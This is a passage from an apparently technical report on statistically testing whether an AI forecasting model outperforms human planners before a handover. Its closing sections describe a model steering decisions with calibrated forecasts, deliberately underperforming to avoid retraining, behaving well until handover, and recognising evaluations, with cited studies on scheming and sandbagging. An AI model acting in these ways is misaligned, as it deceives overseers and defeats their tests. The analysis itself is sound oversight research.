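The tests in earlier sections assume different degrees of stability, so if the model's advantage varies, what a result in its favour means depends on the test.

| Method | What a clear result still shows |
|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano test | At best, roughly, that the model was ahead on average over this record |
| Giacomini and White's test | Someone could have predicted, at some point, which forecaster would do better |
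| E-process for the strong null | The model was better on at least one question |
| E-process for the weak null | The model's average advantage was above zero at some point |
| Confidence sequence | The range of its average advantage up to now |

The Diebold–Mariano test loses the most power, because it treats the expected score difference as a single constant. It can lose all its power when one forecaster leads for part of the record and the other leads for the rest. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) prove in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* that a single extreme week can have the same effect. Suppose one week's difference, D, dwarfs all the others in a record of n weeks. The average difference is then about D/n and the standard deviation about |D|/√n, so the standard error is about |D|/n. The statistic is therefore close to 1 or −1 however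 large D is, and the test cannot reject equality.

Brier differences never exceed 1, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose that in one week out of 100 the model's score is worse by a full point. If the forecasters do equally well on average in the other 99 weeks, and d has a standard deviation of 0.05 in those weeks, the test statistic is only about −0.9.

An extreme period can also hide a previously clear advantage. Iacone and colleagues compared professional forecasters' estimates of current American economic growth with a naive forecast of no growth. The Diebold–Mariano test showed an advantage for the professionals until the data included the Covid-19 recession. They recommend leaving such short periods out of the main comparison and examining them separately. One of their tests checks whether the score difference in the unusual period is further from the average than,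 say, 95% of ordinary differences. The agency has to identify the period from outside information, such as an official declaration of an epidemic, not from the scores. It should also report the epidemic weeks prominently, since they may matter more than all the others.

The anytime-valid methods keep their guarantees through all these changes because their proofs don't assume stability. But the guarantees concern past averages, which respond slowly to change. Arnold and colleagues simulated one forecaster with a constant error, one that improved and one that got worse. The worsening forecaster had the best average up to question 153, then the constant one led until the improving one overtook it at question 550. The improving forecaster had been making smaller errors than the other two before then, but its larger early errors had kept its average behind.

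### Having done better and going to do better

Suppose the model has an advantage of 0.02 on each of 1,000 questions. Then the new clinic opens, neither forecaster adjusts, and the model has a disadvantage of 0.10 on every question from then on. It starts this period with a total lead of 20 points. After k more questions, its average advantage is

(20 − 0.10k) / (1,000 + k)

The average stays positive for another 200 questions, which is 20 weeks with ten hospitals. An agency that followed the model during those weeks would lose everything it had gained.

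The e-process from the earlier section, with λ = 0.25, would typically stand at about 35 when the clinic opens, enough to reject the weak null. It would fall below 20 after about 20 more questions, but this would show only that the evidence for the model was weakening. A second e-process, measuring evidence that the team was ahead on average, would need about 420 questions after the change to reach 20.

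The prize in a forecasting competition can go to whichever forecaster has done better so far, but a handover depends on which one will do better in the future. Choe and Ramdas warn that no method can establish which will do better without a further assumption.

Suppose two worlds have the same first 1,000 questions, forecasts and true chances. On question 1,001, the team forecasts 0.6 and the model 0.8. In the first world the true chance is 0.8, so the model has an advantage of 0.04. In the second it is 0.6, so the team has an advantage of the same size. Any rule that uses only the record and the two new forecasts must return "the model will be better" equally often in both worlds. If it correctly returns that answer 95% of the time in the first world, it wrongly returns it 95% of the time in the second. More data do not help, because the two worlds can share a record of any length.

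Choe and Ramdas leave the extra assumption to the judgement of whoever uses the result. The agency should therefore write its assumption down, so that others can dispute it.

### Assumptions that support a forecast of the advantage

The strongest common assumption is that the advantage is constant:

δₜ = δ for every past and future question

The average past advantage and the next advantage are then the same number, so any valid limit for one is also valid for the other. In the example, the one-sided 95% lower limit at question 1,000 is about 0.002, so the agency could expect at least that advantage on the next question. The opening of the clinic would break the assumption behind this.

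Exchangeability is weaker. It means that every ordering of the score differences, past and future together, is equally likely. The advantage may vary greatly between questions, as long as nothing marks out the coming questions from the earlier ones. The gap between the average d over n past questions and the average over the next k then has a standard error of

SD × √(1/n + 1/k)

If the model's average lead over 1,000 past questions is 0.02, with an SD of 0.17, its average lead over the next 200 should fall between about −0.006 and 0.046 in 95% of cases. The model might finish the winter slightly behind even if nothing had changed. This range assumes exchangeability, which is doubtful when the record covers a summer and the decisions concern a winter, or when the planners are steadily improving.

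A third assumption allows gradual change. Suppose the advantage falls by at most r from one question to the next. The next advantage is then at least the latest one minus r, at least the one before that minus 2r, and so on. Averaging these limits over the last w questions subtracts r(1 + 2 + … + w)/w. If the advantage averaged at least L over those w questions, then

next advantage ≥ L − r(w + 1)/2

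The agency has to choose w in advance, just as it chooses the margin and the betting rule, and then estimate L from the scores. Suppose the observed average is 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.16, the questions are independent and r is 0.0001. The table uses a one-sided 95% limit for L.

| Window (w) | Lower limit for the average (L) | Deduction for drift | Lower limit for the next advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
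| 50 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.050 | −0.018 |

A short window gives a noisy average, and a long one includes questions too old to be informative. The best length is about (1.645 × SD/r)^⅔, or 190 questions here, so a longer record does not improve the forecast.

The assurance is also temporary, because the deduction for the question k steps ahead, r(k + (w − 1)/2), grows with k. With a window of 200, the lower limit stays above zero for only about 114 questions, or eleven weeks, after which the agency needs fresh results.

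The agency cannot determine the future value of r from the record. It has to argue for a value from what it knows about hospitals, influenza and the model's development, and a sudden break makes any small value wrong. When the clinic opened, the advantage fell by 0.12 in one step, 1,200 times the assumed limit. The assumption is even less secure if the model might deliberately behave differently once it has authority.

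### Rolling comparisons

An agency that cannot rule out a sudden change can try to detect it quickly, most simply by averaging scores over recent questions only. Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, used this idea to build a "fluctuation test". It computes a Diebold–Mariano statistic over a window of fixed length, moves the window through the record, and takes the largest absolute value. The threshold is higher than for a single window because a large value is more likely to occur by chance when there are many windows.

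In the example, 100 questions after the clinic opens, a window of the latest 100 questions contains only new ones. The window's average is then about −0.10, five standard errors below zero, while the average over the whole record is still +0.009.

Iacone and colleagues report that in the original simulations, windows covering a tenth of the record gave unreliable false-positive rates in small samples, while longer windows were less able to detect instability. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) notes that the test handles only one window length and one forecast horizon at a time, and instead searches many periods and horizons jointly. Giacomini and Rossi proposed a second test, for a single lasting reversal, that would fit the clinic better. Both tests were designed for a record of fixed length, so an agency that repeated either one every Monday would again raise its false-positive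 rate.

### Alarms with a known rate of false positives

Change detection is designed for continuous monitoring. An alarm system has an average run length, the average number of questions before a false alarm if nothing changes, and a detection delay, the number of questions between a real change and the alarm. Making the system more sensitive shortens the delay but also shortens the run length.

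Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build such alarms from betting tests. The agency now bets that the model has become worse than the team. An ordinary e-process works badly here, because by the time the change comes it has lost most of its stake. The agency therefore starts a new game with a fresh stake of 1 at every question, while keeping all the old games running. The total M follows a simple rule:

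new M = multiplier × (old M + 1)

M starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold, say 1,000. As long as the model is no worse than the team on any question, none of the games grows on average. An agency that stops after τ questions has put in τ stakes, so the expected value of M when it stops is at most the expected value of τ. Since M is at least 1,000 when the alarm sounds, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 questions, or about two years with ten hospitals. The guarantee holds however the chances vary, provided the model remains no worse than the team on every question. If the model was already worse in holiday weeks, the agency would have to build a tolerance for that into the bets.

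Suppose the team forecasts 0.6, the model 0.8, and the agency places its bets as if the true chance had fallen to 0.6. Each stake is multiplied by 0.6/0.7 if admissions pass the number and by 0.4/0.3 if they do not. If g is the average growth in the logarithm of a stake after the change and v is its variance, Shin and colleagues show that the average delay is at most

ln(threshold)/g + v/g² + 1

when the questions after the change are independent and alike. The table applies this limit to a severe change and a milder one.

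| Average run length at least | Delay at most, if the model becomes worse by 0.10 | Delay at most, if worse by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 59 | 297 |
| 1,000 questions | 85 | 399 |
| 10,000 questions | 111 | 501 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 26 questions to the limit for the severe change, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold. The size of the change affects the delay much more. With a threshold of 1,000, the agency would detect the clinic's effect within 85 questions on average, well before the running average turned negative at 200. Detection would be slower if hospitals shared an influenza wave, because the agency would have to bet on weekly averages.

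The method also works when nobody can model the data. Shin and colleagues applied it to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and required an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

With an average run length of 1,000, false alarms will still eventually come. An agency that wants at most a 5% chance of ever having one can give successive games ever smaller starting stakes that add up to no more than 1. If the game that begins at question j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)), a game that begins at question 1,001 starts with about a millionth. With an alarm at 20, the limit on the delay after the clinic opens rises from 85 to about 196 questions, and a later change would raise it further. *Non-partitioned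 e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off between controlling false alarms more strictly and detecting changes sooner.

E-detectors require the agency to define the acceptable state beforehand. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) presents a method without this requirement. It compares a confidence sequence that runs forward from the start of the record with one that runs backward from the latest observation, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. This would detect a drop in the model's advantage from 0.06 to 0.01, even though the model is still ahead.

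### Tracking the model's own losses

After a handover the planners may stop forecasting, and the agency can then no longer calculate d. It can still monitor the model's own loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare the model's average loss since deployment with its average loss on earlier test data. They raise an alarm when

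lower limit on the loss since deployment > upper limit on the earlier loss + tolerance

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if conditions drift throughout. The tolerance lets the agency ignore harmless changes, which people may be bad at recognising. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and gave them to a network trained on clean ones. Shifting the digits looked like the mildest distortion to people, but it harmed the network's performance most.

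With this method, as with the running average, many good months can mask a recent decline. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average loss over the whole period since deployment. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every question and raising the alarm when any test rejects. As with e-detectors, the guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one.

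A rise in the model's loss does not show that the planners would have done better. If an unusual winter makes admissions harder to predict, the model's and the planners' losses both rise, and the alarm may sound even though the model's advantage is intact. To tell whether the model has lost its advantage, the agency needs the planners to keep forecasting at least a random sample of questions. Any alarm is useful only if the agency has already decided how it will respond.

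### New versions of the model

If the developers announce a new version of the model, the agency will know about the change without having to detect it, but it will still have to decide how much of the old record counts.

If each version is tested separately at the 5% level, the chance that at least one bad version passes grows with every attempt, as it did for the developer with fifty versions. Sun and colleagues solve a similar problem for AI systems that analyse data. They freeze each proposed version and test it on newly simulated data before anyone uses it, and they give version r a fraction 6/(π²r²) of the total allowed error rate. These fractions add up to 1 over an unlimited number of versions, so the chance of ever approving a bad one stays within that total.

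The validation method was tested on two AI analysts that another model kept modifying, one for drug studies and one for product launches. The target false-positive rate was 0.05, but without validation the rates reached 0.098 and 0.183. With validation they stayed at or below 0.045, and the analysts kept 82% and 96% of the power that the best valid updates would have given.

For a hospital agency with a total error rate of 5%, the first version would have to pass at the 3% level and the tenth at 0.03%. With an advantage of 0.04 and an SD of 0.16, the number of questions needed for 80% power rises from 99 to about 118 for the first version and 292 for the tenth. Unlike Sun and colleagues, who can simulate as many datasets as they like, the agency has to wait for real admissions, so frequent updates could arrive faster than it can test them.

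The old version's record can carry over to the new version if their forecasts stay close. If the two versions forecast m and m′ for the same event with outcome y, their Brier losses differ by (m′ − m)(m′ + m − 2y), which is never more than twice the gap between the forecasts. If the new version always stays within 0.005 of the old one, its advantage over the team is at most 0.01 smaller. The agency can check the gap before any outcomes arrive, as long as it keeps the old version running. It could also refuse all updates, but the model would gradually go out of date.

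### Combining the forecasters instead of choosing one

The agency can use both forecasters instead of predicting which will be better. It starts with a weight of ½ on each. After every outcome, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its own forecast is the weighted average of the two forecasts.

Multiply together the probabilities that the team gave to all the actual outcomes and call the product H. Call the model's product M and the combination's C. The updating rule makes C exactly ½H + ½M, so C is at least half of the larger product. The total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the product, and therefore

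combination's total loss ≤ better forecaster's total loss + ln 2

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the combination's average loss over 1,000 questions is at most 0.0007 higher than the better forecaster's. This bound holds for every possible sequence of events. It needs no assumption about the future because it does not identify in advance which forecaster will be better. Similarly, for the Brier score, weights proportional to exp(−½ × total Brier loss) keep the combination's total loss within 2 ln 2, or about 1.4 points, of the better forecaster's.

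The better forecaster over the whole record may not be the better one now. In the clinic example, the model leads by about 42 points of logarithmic loss after 1,000 questions, then its lead shrinks by about 0.25 points per question. The combination would still rely almost entirely on the model for most of the 169 questions it would take to erase that lead.

The "fixed-share" method, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, responds much faster. After each update, it moves a small fraction s of each forecaster's weight to the other, so neither weight ever falls below s. With s = 0.001, the team's weight would overtake the model's within about 27 questions of the clinic's opening. Compared with an ideal agency that switched forecasters k times in n questions, always at the best moment, the total extra loss is at most

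ln 2 + k × ln(1/s) + (n − 1 − k) × ln(1/(1 − s))

For one switch in 1,200 questions, this is about 8.8 points. Without sharing, the combination would typically end about 43 points behind the same ideal. With a larger s, the combination adapts to changes faster but loses more points when nothing changes.

Neither method settles whether to hand over decisions. Both need the planners to keep forecasting every question, which removes much of the saving from a handover, and both do badly if the planners and the model are wrong at the same time. A method can also have a small total loss but fail seriously on the questions that matter most. In the earlier example, the planners correctly gave an epidemic a 1% chance each week and the model always gave it zero. After 100 weeks without an epidemic, the equal-weight method would put 73% of its weight on the model and forecast only a 0.27% chance. If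 an epidemic then came, the combination's total loss would still be within ln 2 of the planners'. But an agency that prepares whenever the forecast chance exceeds 0.5% would have prepared if it had used the planners' forecast, and would not have prepared using the combined one.

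## When the predictor behaves strategically

A forecaster who knows the test can choose forecasts in order to pass it, whereas a new clinic or a milder winter changes a model's advantage regardless of how the agency measures it. Economists have mostly studied forecasters who know nothing about the events but want to pass as experts. An overseer of AI also has to consider a model that has learned a great deal about the events but whose training has given it an aim other than accuracy.

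### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A forecaster's calibration score is the average squared gap between each probability she used and how often the event then happened, weighted by the number of times she used that probability. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can bring this score close to zero on every possible sequence of outcomes.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) explain the proof as a game. The forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An opponent called Nature chooses the outcomes and tries to make the forecaster's score as bad as possible.

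If Nature had to reveal its plan first, including any randomization, the forecaster could easily calculate the chance of each event from the plan and the outcomes so far, then round it to the nearest tenth. In the weeks when she forecast 0.3, the chance would have been between 0.25 and 0.35, so over a long record the event's frequency in those weeks would almost certainly be in or very near that range. Her score would be at most about 0.05², or 0.0025.

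By the minimax theorem, the order in which the two sides announce their randomised plans in such a game does not matter. There must therefore be a randomised forecasting method that achieves the same expected score without knowing Nature's plan. The method must be randomised because an opponent who knew a deterministic method could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 0.5.

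Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose an event happens every second week. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasts of 0.9 for the weeks when the event happens and 0.1 for the other weeks are miscalibrated, but they have a better Brier score of 0.01.

An ignorant forecaster can still pass if calibration is checked separately in odd and even weeks, or after every epidemic. Foster and Vohra report that, in the long run, she can satisfy every rule of this kind that a computer program could apply, even if her forecasts are far from the true chances of future events.

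### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to a very wide class of tests. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of questions and, whatever the true chances are, anyone who reports them passes at least 95% of the time. Then some random forecasting method passes at least 95% of the time on every sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the same game. If the forecaster knew Nature's plan, they could report the probabilities it implies and pass at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem again shows that a random method can do as well without seeing the plan.

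Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, prove the same result without a fixed deadline. It holds for any test that rarely rejects the truth and uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. One of their examples is a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. To pass it, the forecaster begins with 0.5. After that, she forecasts 1 whenever her forecasts add up to less than the number of events so far, and 0 whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than 0.5, so after 100 weeks her average forecast is within 0.005 of the frequency.

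Some tests escape these theorems by also using the forecasts that someone would have made if events had gone differently. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, with probability one, and that every randomized forecasting method fails on some sequences of outcomes. A planning team could hardly write down its forecasts for every possible winter. A frozen model is easier to test because the agency can run a copy of it on invented histories.

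However, this escape requires unlimited data. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that for any test that rarely rejects the truth and any date fixed beforehand, an ignorant forecaster can avoid rejection until that date with high probability.

Limits on computing power can also keep an ignorant forecaster from reliably passing a test. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that such a forecaster can be sure of passing only if she can factor large numbers. They conclude that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, which is roughly the situation when a hospital agency tests a large model.

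### Why a threshold against a benchmark helps

All these theorems assume that the test must pass a forecaster who reports the true chances, whatever they are. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* also shows what happens without this requirement. Suppose the agency knows that the true chances are usually well away from 50%. It can then adopt a test that passes a forecaster only if her forecasts gave the actual outcomes at least, say, 20 times the probability that a constant forecast of 50% gave them. With enough data, anyone who knows the chances will probably pass. A forecaster who doesn't know them has no method that guarantees passing, because if the outcomes were coin tosses, nearly every forecaster would fail.

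The agency's tests of superiority work the same way, with the planners as the benchmark. Suppose the planners' forecasts are the true chances. Then the model is no better on any question, however it chooses its forecasts, so both the strong and the weak null are true. By Ville's inequality, the e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. No ignorant method can therefore pass more than 5% of the time on every sequence, because it would have to do so on sequences drawn from these chances too.

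These tests avoid Sandroni's conclusion because they sometimes fail a perfect forecaster. If the planners already know the true probabilities, a model that predicts those same probabilities cannot show an advantage over them. Failing the model in that case does the agency little harm, since it would not need a better forecaster.

The threshold matters because a forecaster who knows nothing can easily beat a benchmark by a small margin. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) considers a test that passes anyone whose forecasts made the observed sequence more likely than a known benchmark did. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers. An ignorant forecaster can pick one at random, give it a probability of zero and raise the benchmark's probabilities for all the others in proportion. She fails only if the sequence she picked occurs, so she has at least a 99.9% chance of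 passing whatever the answers turn out to be. But if the benchmark treats every question as a coin toss, then when she passes, her forecasts make the observed sequence only 1,024/1,023 times as likely as the benchmark does, far short of the threshold of 20.

### Comparisons with an informed rival

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, compare two forecasters, assuming that one of them knows the true chances. Their test favours the forecaster who gave the actual outcomes the higher probability overall. After a fixed number of questions, it very probably identifies the informed forecaster, unless the other has made nearly the same forecasts.

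Adding an informed rival changes the setting that Sandroni's theorem assumes. Suppose that each week a coin toss sets the chance of an event at either 0.1 or 0.9. A forecaster who cannot see the toss is correct to answer 0.5 every week, so no test of her forecasts alone should reject them. But a rival who sees the toss can forecast the actual chance each week. After 20 weeks, the rival's forecasts will typically have assigned the outcomes about 1,600 times the probability that hers did.

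An inequality in Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives an idea of how many questions this takes. Let R be the ignorant forecaster's probability for an outcome divided by the informed forecaster's. If their forecasts differ by g, then

expected value of √R ≤ √(1 − g²)

Over n such questions, the expected square root of the total ratio is at most (1 − g²)^(n/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the ignorant forecaster is level or ahead has the same upper bound. For a gap of 0.2, this bound falls below 5% after 147 questions. It holds even if the chances change every week.

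Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, instead use a cross-calibration test, which groups questions by the combination of forecasts. In the weeks when the planners forecast 0.6 and the model 0.8, admissions cannot exceed the threshold both 60% and 80% of the time, so a long series of such weeks must count against at least one of them. A forecaster who knows the true chances passes the test with probability one, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one fails for all but a topologically small set of true processes, though a set that is small in this sense need not be improbable.

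Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, do not assume that anyone is informed. They start from three properties that a comparison should have:

- It treats the two forecasters alike.
- If one forecaster's probabilities are correct, it is unlikely to end up strongly favouring the other.
- If one forecaster gave an event a much higher probability than the other did, that forecaster has some chance of being favoured when the event happens.

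Let F and G be the probabilities that the first and second forecasters gave to the whole sequence of outcomes so far. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that essentially the only rule with all three properties is to give the first forecaster a rating of F/(F + G). This rating equals the first forecaster's weight in the combination method described earlier, when both forecasters start with weight ½.

The rating only compares the forecasters with each other. In their example, the true chance of rain is 50%, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. If it rains on 10 days out of 20, the first has a rating above 0.9999, although both are wrong. They also show that no test can always rank a correct forecaster first, because two different sets of forecasts may be too similar to tell apart from the outcomes.

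| Test | Who has to be informed | If nobody is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Najjar and Weinstein | One of the two forecasters | It favours whoever gave the outcomes the higher probability |
| Cross-calibration | At least one forecaster | Someone who knows the others' methods can pass |
| Kavaler and Smorodinsky | Nobody | It still gives a relative rating |

### When the overseer is the less informed party

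An overseer considering a handover usually suspects that the model has more information than they do. If it does, these comparisons rightly favour the model. But outperforming poorly informed planners does not show that the model has good information.

Suppose the planners forecast 0.6 in a long series of weeks when admissions pass the number 80% of the time. A program that knows nothing about hospitals can read their forecast, look up how often the event followed that forecast in the past, and report that frequency. Its reports soon settle near 0.8, and it gains 0.04 per question over the planners, which is the model's whole advantage in the running example. The gain equals the planners' calibration score, here (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. *Calibeating*, by Foster and Hart, studies this way of using forecasters' own forecasts to beat them. The improvement is real, but it would end if the planners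 stopped forecasting.

The agency can check for this by applying the same correction to the planners' forecasts and also comparing the model with the corrected forecasts. If the model beats them, it has added something besides a correction of the planners' habits.

Stewart studies a tester who compares an expert's forecasts with her own. The expert knows how she forecasts, so he can get ahead and then copy her. Suppose the tester correctly forecasts 0.5 every week. The expert first forecasts 0.525, which puts him ahead by a factor of 1.05 if the event happens. If it doesn't, he forecasts 0.553, then 0.618, then 0.808 in the following weeks until the event happens. Each forecast is chosen to give him the same lead if it succeeds, much as a gambler doubles the bet after every loss. He has a 15/16 chance of getting ahead within four weeks, after which he copies the tester's forecasts indefinitely.

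To fix this, Stewart requires the expert's forecasts to keep differing from the tester's by enough that the squared differences sum to infinity. He proves that an expert who knows only the tester's beliefs then fails with probability one, if those beliefs correctly describe how the true chances arise. An informed expert passes unless the tester quickly learns the chances for herself. This guarantee requires an infinite record, so it is more practical for the agency to set a demanding threshold, such as an e-value of 20, which the doubling trick would reach at most 5% of the time.

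The agency might want to bring in a second model as an informed rival. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of their test for this purpose. Two uninformed forecasters will both pass it only on a small set of sequences, but it may also fail some genuine experts. The result assumes that the forecasters cannot coordinate their random choices, which may not be true of two copies of the same model or two models trained on much the same data.

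Relying on competition alone is also unsafe. *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) considers tests designed to pick out a forecaster who knows the truth. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, it shows that when none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can still independently produce false forecasts that pass, however events unfold.

### Contracts that only informed forecasters accept

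A tester may be able to get uninformed forecasters to opt out. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni describe a contract that pays for forecasts and imposes a larger penalty if the test rejects them. Suppose the reward is worth 1, the penalty is 5, and the test rejects an informed forecaster 5% of the time. Her expected gain is 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75, so she accepts the contract.

If an ignorant forecaster can manipulate the test, she expects the same payoff of 0.75 and also accepts. If she cannot, and would fail 95% of the time in the worst case, her expected payoff in that case is 1 − 4.75 = −3.75. She then declines if she judges the contract by its worst case, as Olszewski and Sandroni assume. A more optimistic forecaster would still accept if she thought she had more than an 80% chance of passing.

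*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that most of this research does not specify what the tester gains from knowing who is an expert. An agency buying a model has a clearer purpose and can set terms for the developer. Suppose the contract is worth $1 million to the developer and the agency charges $100,000 to enter the 100-question test. In the running example, a model with no advantage passes 4.8% of the time, so the developer would expect to lose about $52,000. A model with an advantage of 0.04 passes 74% of the time, so the developer would expect to gain $640,000.

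A fee for every attempt also discourages a developer from entering fifty useless versions and hoping one passes by luck. The fee works only if the developer knows roughly how good the model is and gains little from passing besides the contract. It gives the model itself no reason to be honest, since the developer pays.

### Informed forecasts that serve another aim

An informed model can pass both a calibration test and a test of superiority while steering the agency's decisions. Suppose the agency calls in staff when the forecast is at least 0.5, and the model's training has favoured forecasts that lead to more calls. The true chance is 0.8 in 30% of weeks and 0.2 in the rest. The planners know only the average chance, 0.38, and always forecast that.

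| Share of weeks | True chance | Honest forecast | Steering forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The steering forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The event happens half the time when the model forecasts 0.5 and a fifth of the time when it forecasts 0.2. But the agency now calls in staff in 60% of weeks instead of 30%.

The steering model also has a better Brier score than the planners, by 0.022 per question. With about 226 independent questions, it would have an 80% chance of passing the fixed-date test. But if a needless call and a missed call each add a loss of 0.5, the agency's average loss is 0.19 whether it follows this model or the planners, while with honest forecasts the average loss would be 0.10.

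If the agency scored the forecasts by its own losses, it would find that following the model brings no benefit. A model that steered slightly less would show a small benefit and could still leave most of its information out of its forecasts. Neither score can show how much better the forecasts might have been. The agency would need another well-informed forecaster to find that out.

A forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital with extra staff accepts transfers from its neighbours, so that the chance of admissions passing the number is 0.8 with a call and 0.3 without one. If the agency acts on the model's forecast, a forecast of 0.8 leads to a call and a forecast of 0.3 does not, so either forecast proves accurate. The expected Brier loss is 0.16 for the first and 0.21 for the second. Training on the Brier score favours the forecast of 0.8 because it makes the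 outcome more predictable, whether or not the transfers help patients.

A record collected while the planners still decide contains no evidence of this effect, because the model's forecasts do not yet change anything. The record can also understate the model's skill. If the planners' forecast of 0.8 triggers the call that makes it accurate, a model that had no information about the call may look wrong. The agency can reduce this problem by getting two forecasts each from the planners and the model, one assuming a call and one assuming none, and scoring whichever applies. It should also randomise some calls so that the weeks with and without them are comparable.

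Contests can reward exaggeration even when the questions are independent. Suppose ten equally good models compete for a handover on 25 questions, each about an event with a true chance of 0.8. If all of them forecast 0.8, they tie, and drawing lots gives each a 10% chance. If one forecasts 0.9 instead, it wins outright when at least 22 of the events happen, and the probability of that is 23%. Exaggerating more than doubles the model's chance of winning, although it raises the model's expected Brier loss by 0.01 per question.

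People with a reputation to build also misreport. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022, *Looking into Crystal Balls*) gave laboratory participants private information and a motive to appear well informed, and found that misreporting was pervasive even when honesty could have been an equilibrium. Foster and Vohra give the example of fund managers, who can look good for long periods by taking risks that cause rare but very large losses, much like the earlier model that always gave epidemics a probability of zero.

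### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also have an incentive to predict badly, for example if its developers restrict or retrain models that seem too capable. The easiest way for it to hide an advantage over the planners is to repeat their forecasts. The track record then provides no evidence about which of them forecasts better, no matter how long it is.

A track record is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. A model that lacks the skill being tested has at most a 5% chance of passing a valid test against competent planners, but a capable model can fail deliberately if its training gave it an incentive to. An agency that keeps the planners in charge after such a failure loses only the benefit of better forecasts. It takes a greater risk if it concludes that the model is too weak to need close supervision.

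Selective underperformance could also affect which decisions the agency hands over. If the model forecasts well for large hospitals but copies the planners' forecasts for the others, an agency that tests each group separately would hand over only the decisions about large hospitals.

### Good conduct that ends at handover

Suppose model A will always forecast honestly. Model B gives exactly the same forecasts until the handover and then starts to steer the agency. The probability of any record, given the model that produced it, is a product of four factors for each question:

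- the probability that the agency asks the question
- the probability of the planners' forecast
- the probability of the model's forecast
- the probability of the outcome

Each is a probability given everything that came before it, including the two forecasts in the case of the outcome. Only the third factor depends directly on which model the agency has. A and B agree on every recorded question, so this factor is the same for both, and therefore

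P(record | A) / P(record | B) = 1

This ratio is the Bayes factor between the two models, so a value of 1 leaves the agency's odds unchanged. If the agency gave B a probability of 1% before the first forecast, it should still give B 1% after 100 or 100,000 questions.

The same holds for any possible test. If A and B would agree on every question the agency might ask before the handover, every possible record is equally likely with either model. A test that wrongly flags A 5% of the time will therefore flag B only 5% of the time. Similarly, a very large e-value in the model's favour is as likely for B as for A.

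The earlier argument about two worlds with the same past concerned changes in events, and the agency could answer it by assuming that hospitals and influenza would stay the same. That assumption does not help here, and neither does freezing the model, because B's same parameters can produce different responses once its input reveals that the handover has taken place.

Foster and Vohra make a similar point about forecasts that agree on the first n observations and differ later, and trace it to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. When overseers judge a colleague, they rely on knowledge from outside the record, such as her character or what she would lose if caught, but they have less experience of this kind with models.

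### Whether models recognise tests

Model B has to distinguish the test from what follows. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing.

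Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming, and tested them on 26 kinds of evaluation that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

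*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether investigators could detect deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods that used only the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. A forecasting model could imitate the planners in the same way.

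None of these experiments involved a long record of forecasts, and the models they tested are older than today's best. They show that models can recognise tests and underperform on them, so model B is a realistic concern, but they don't measure how often a forecasting model would behave like B without anyone training it to.

### Secret questions, random audits and evidence from inside the model

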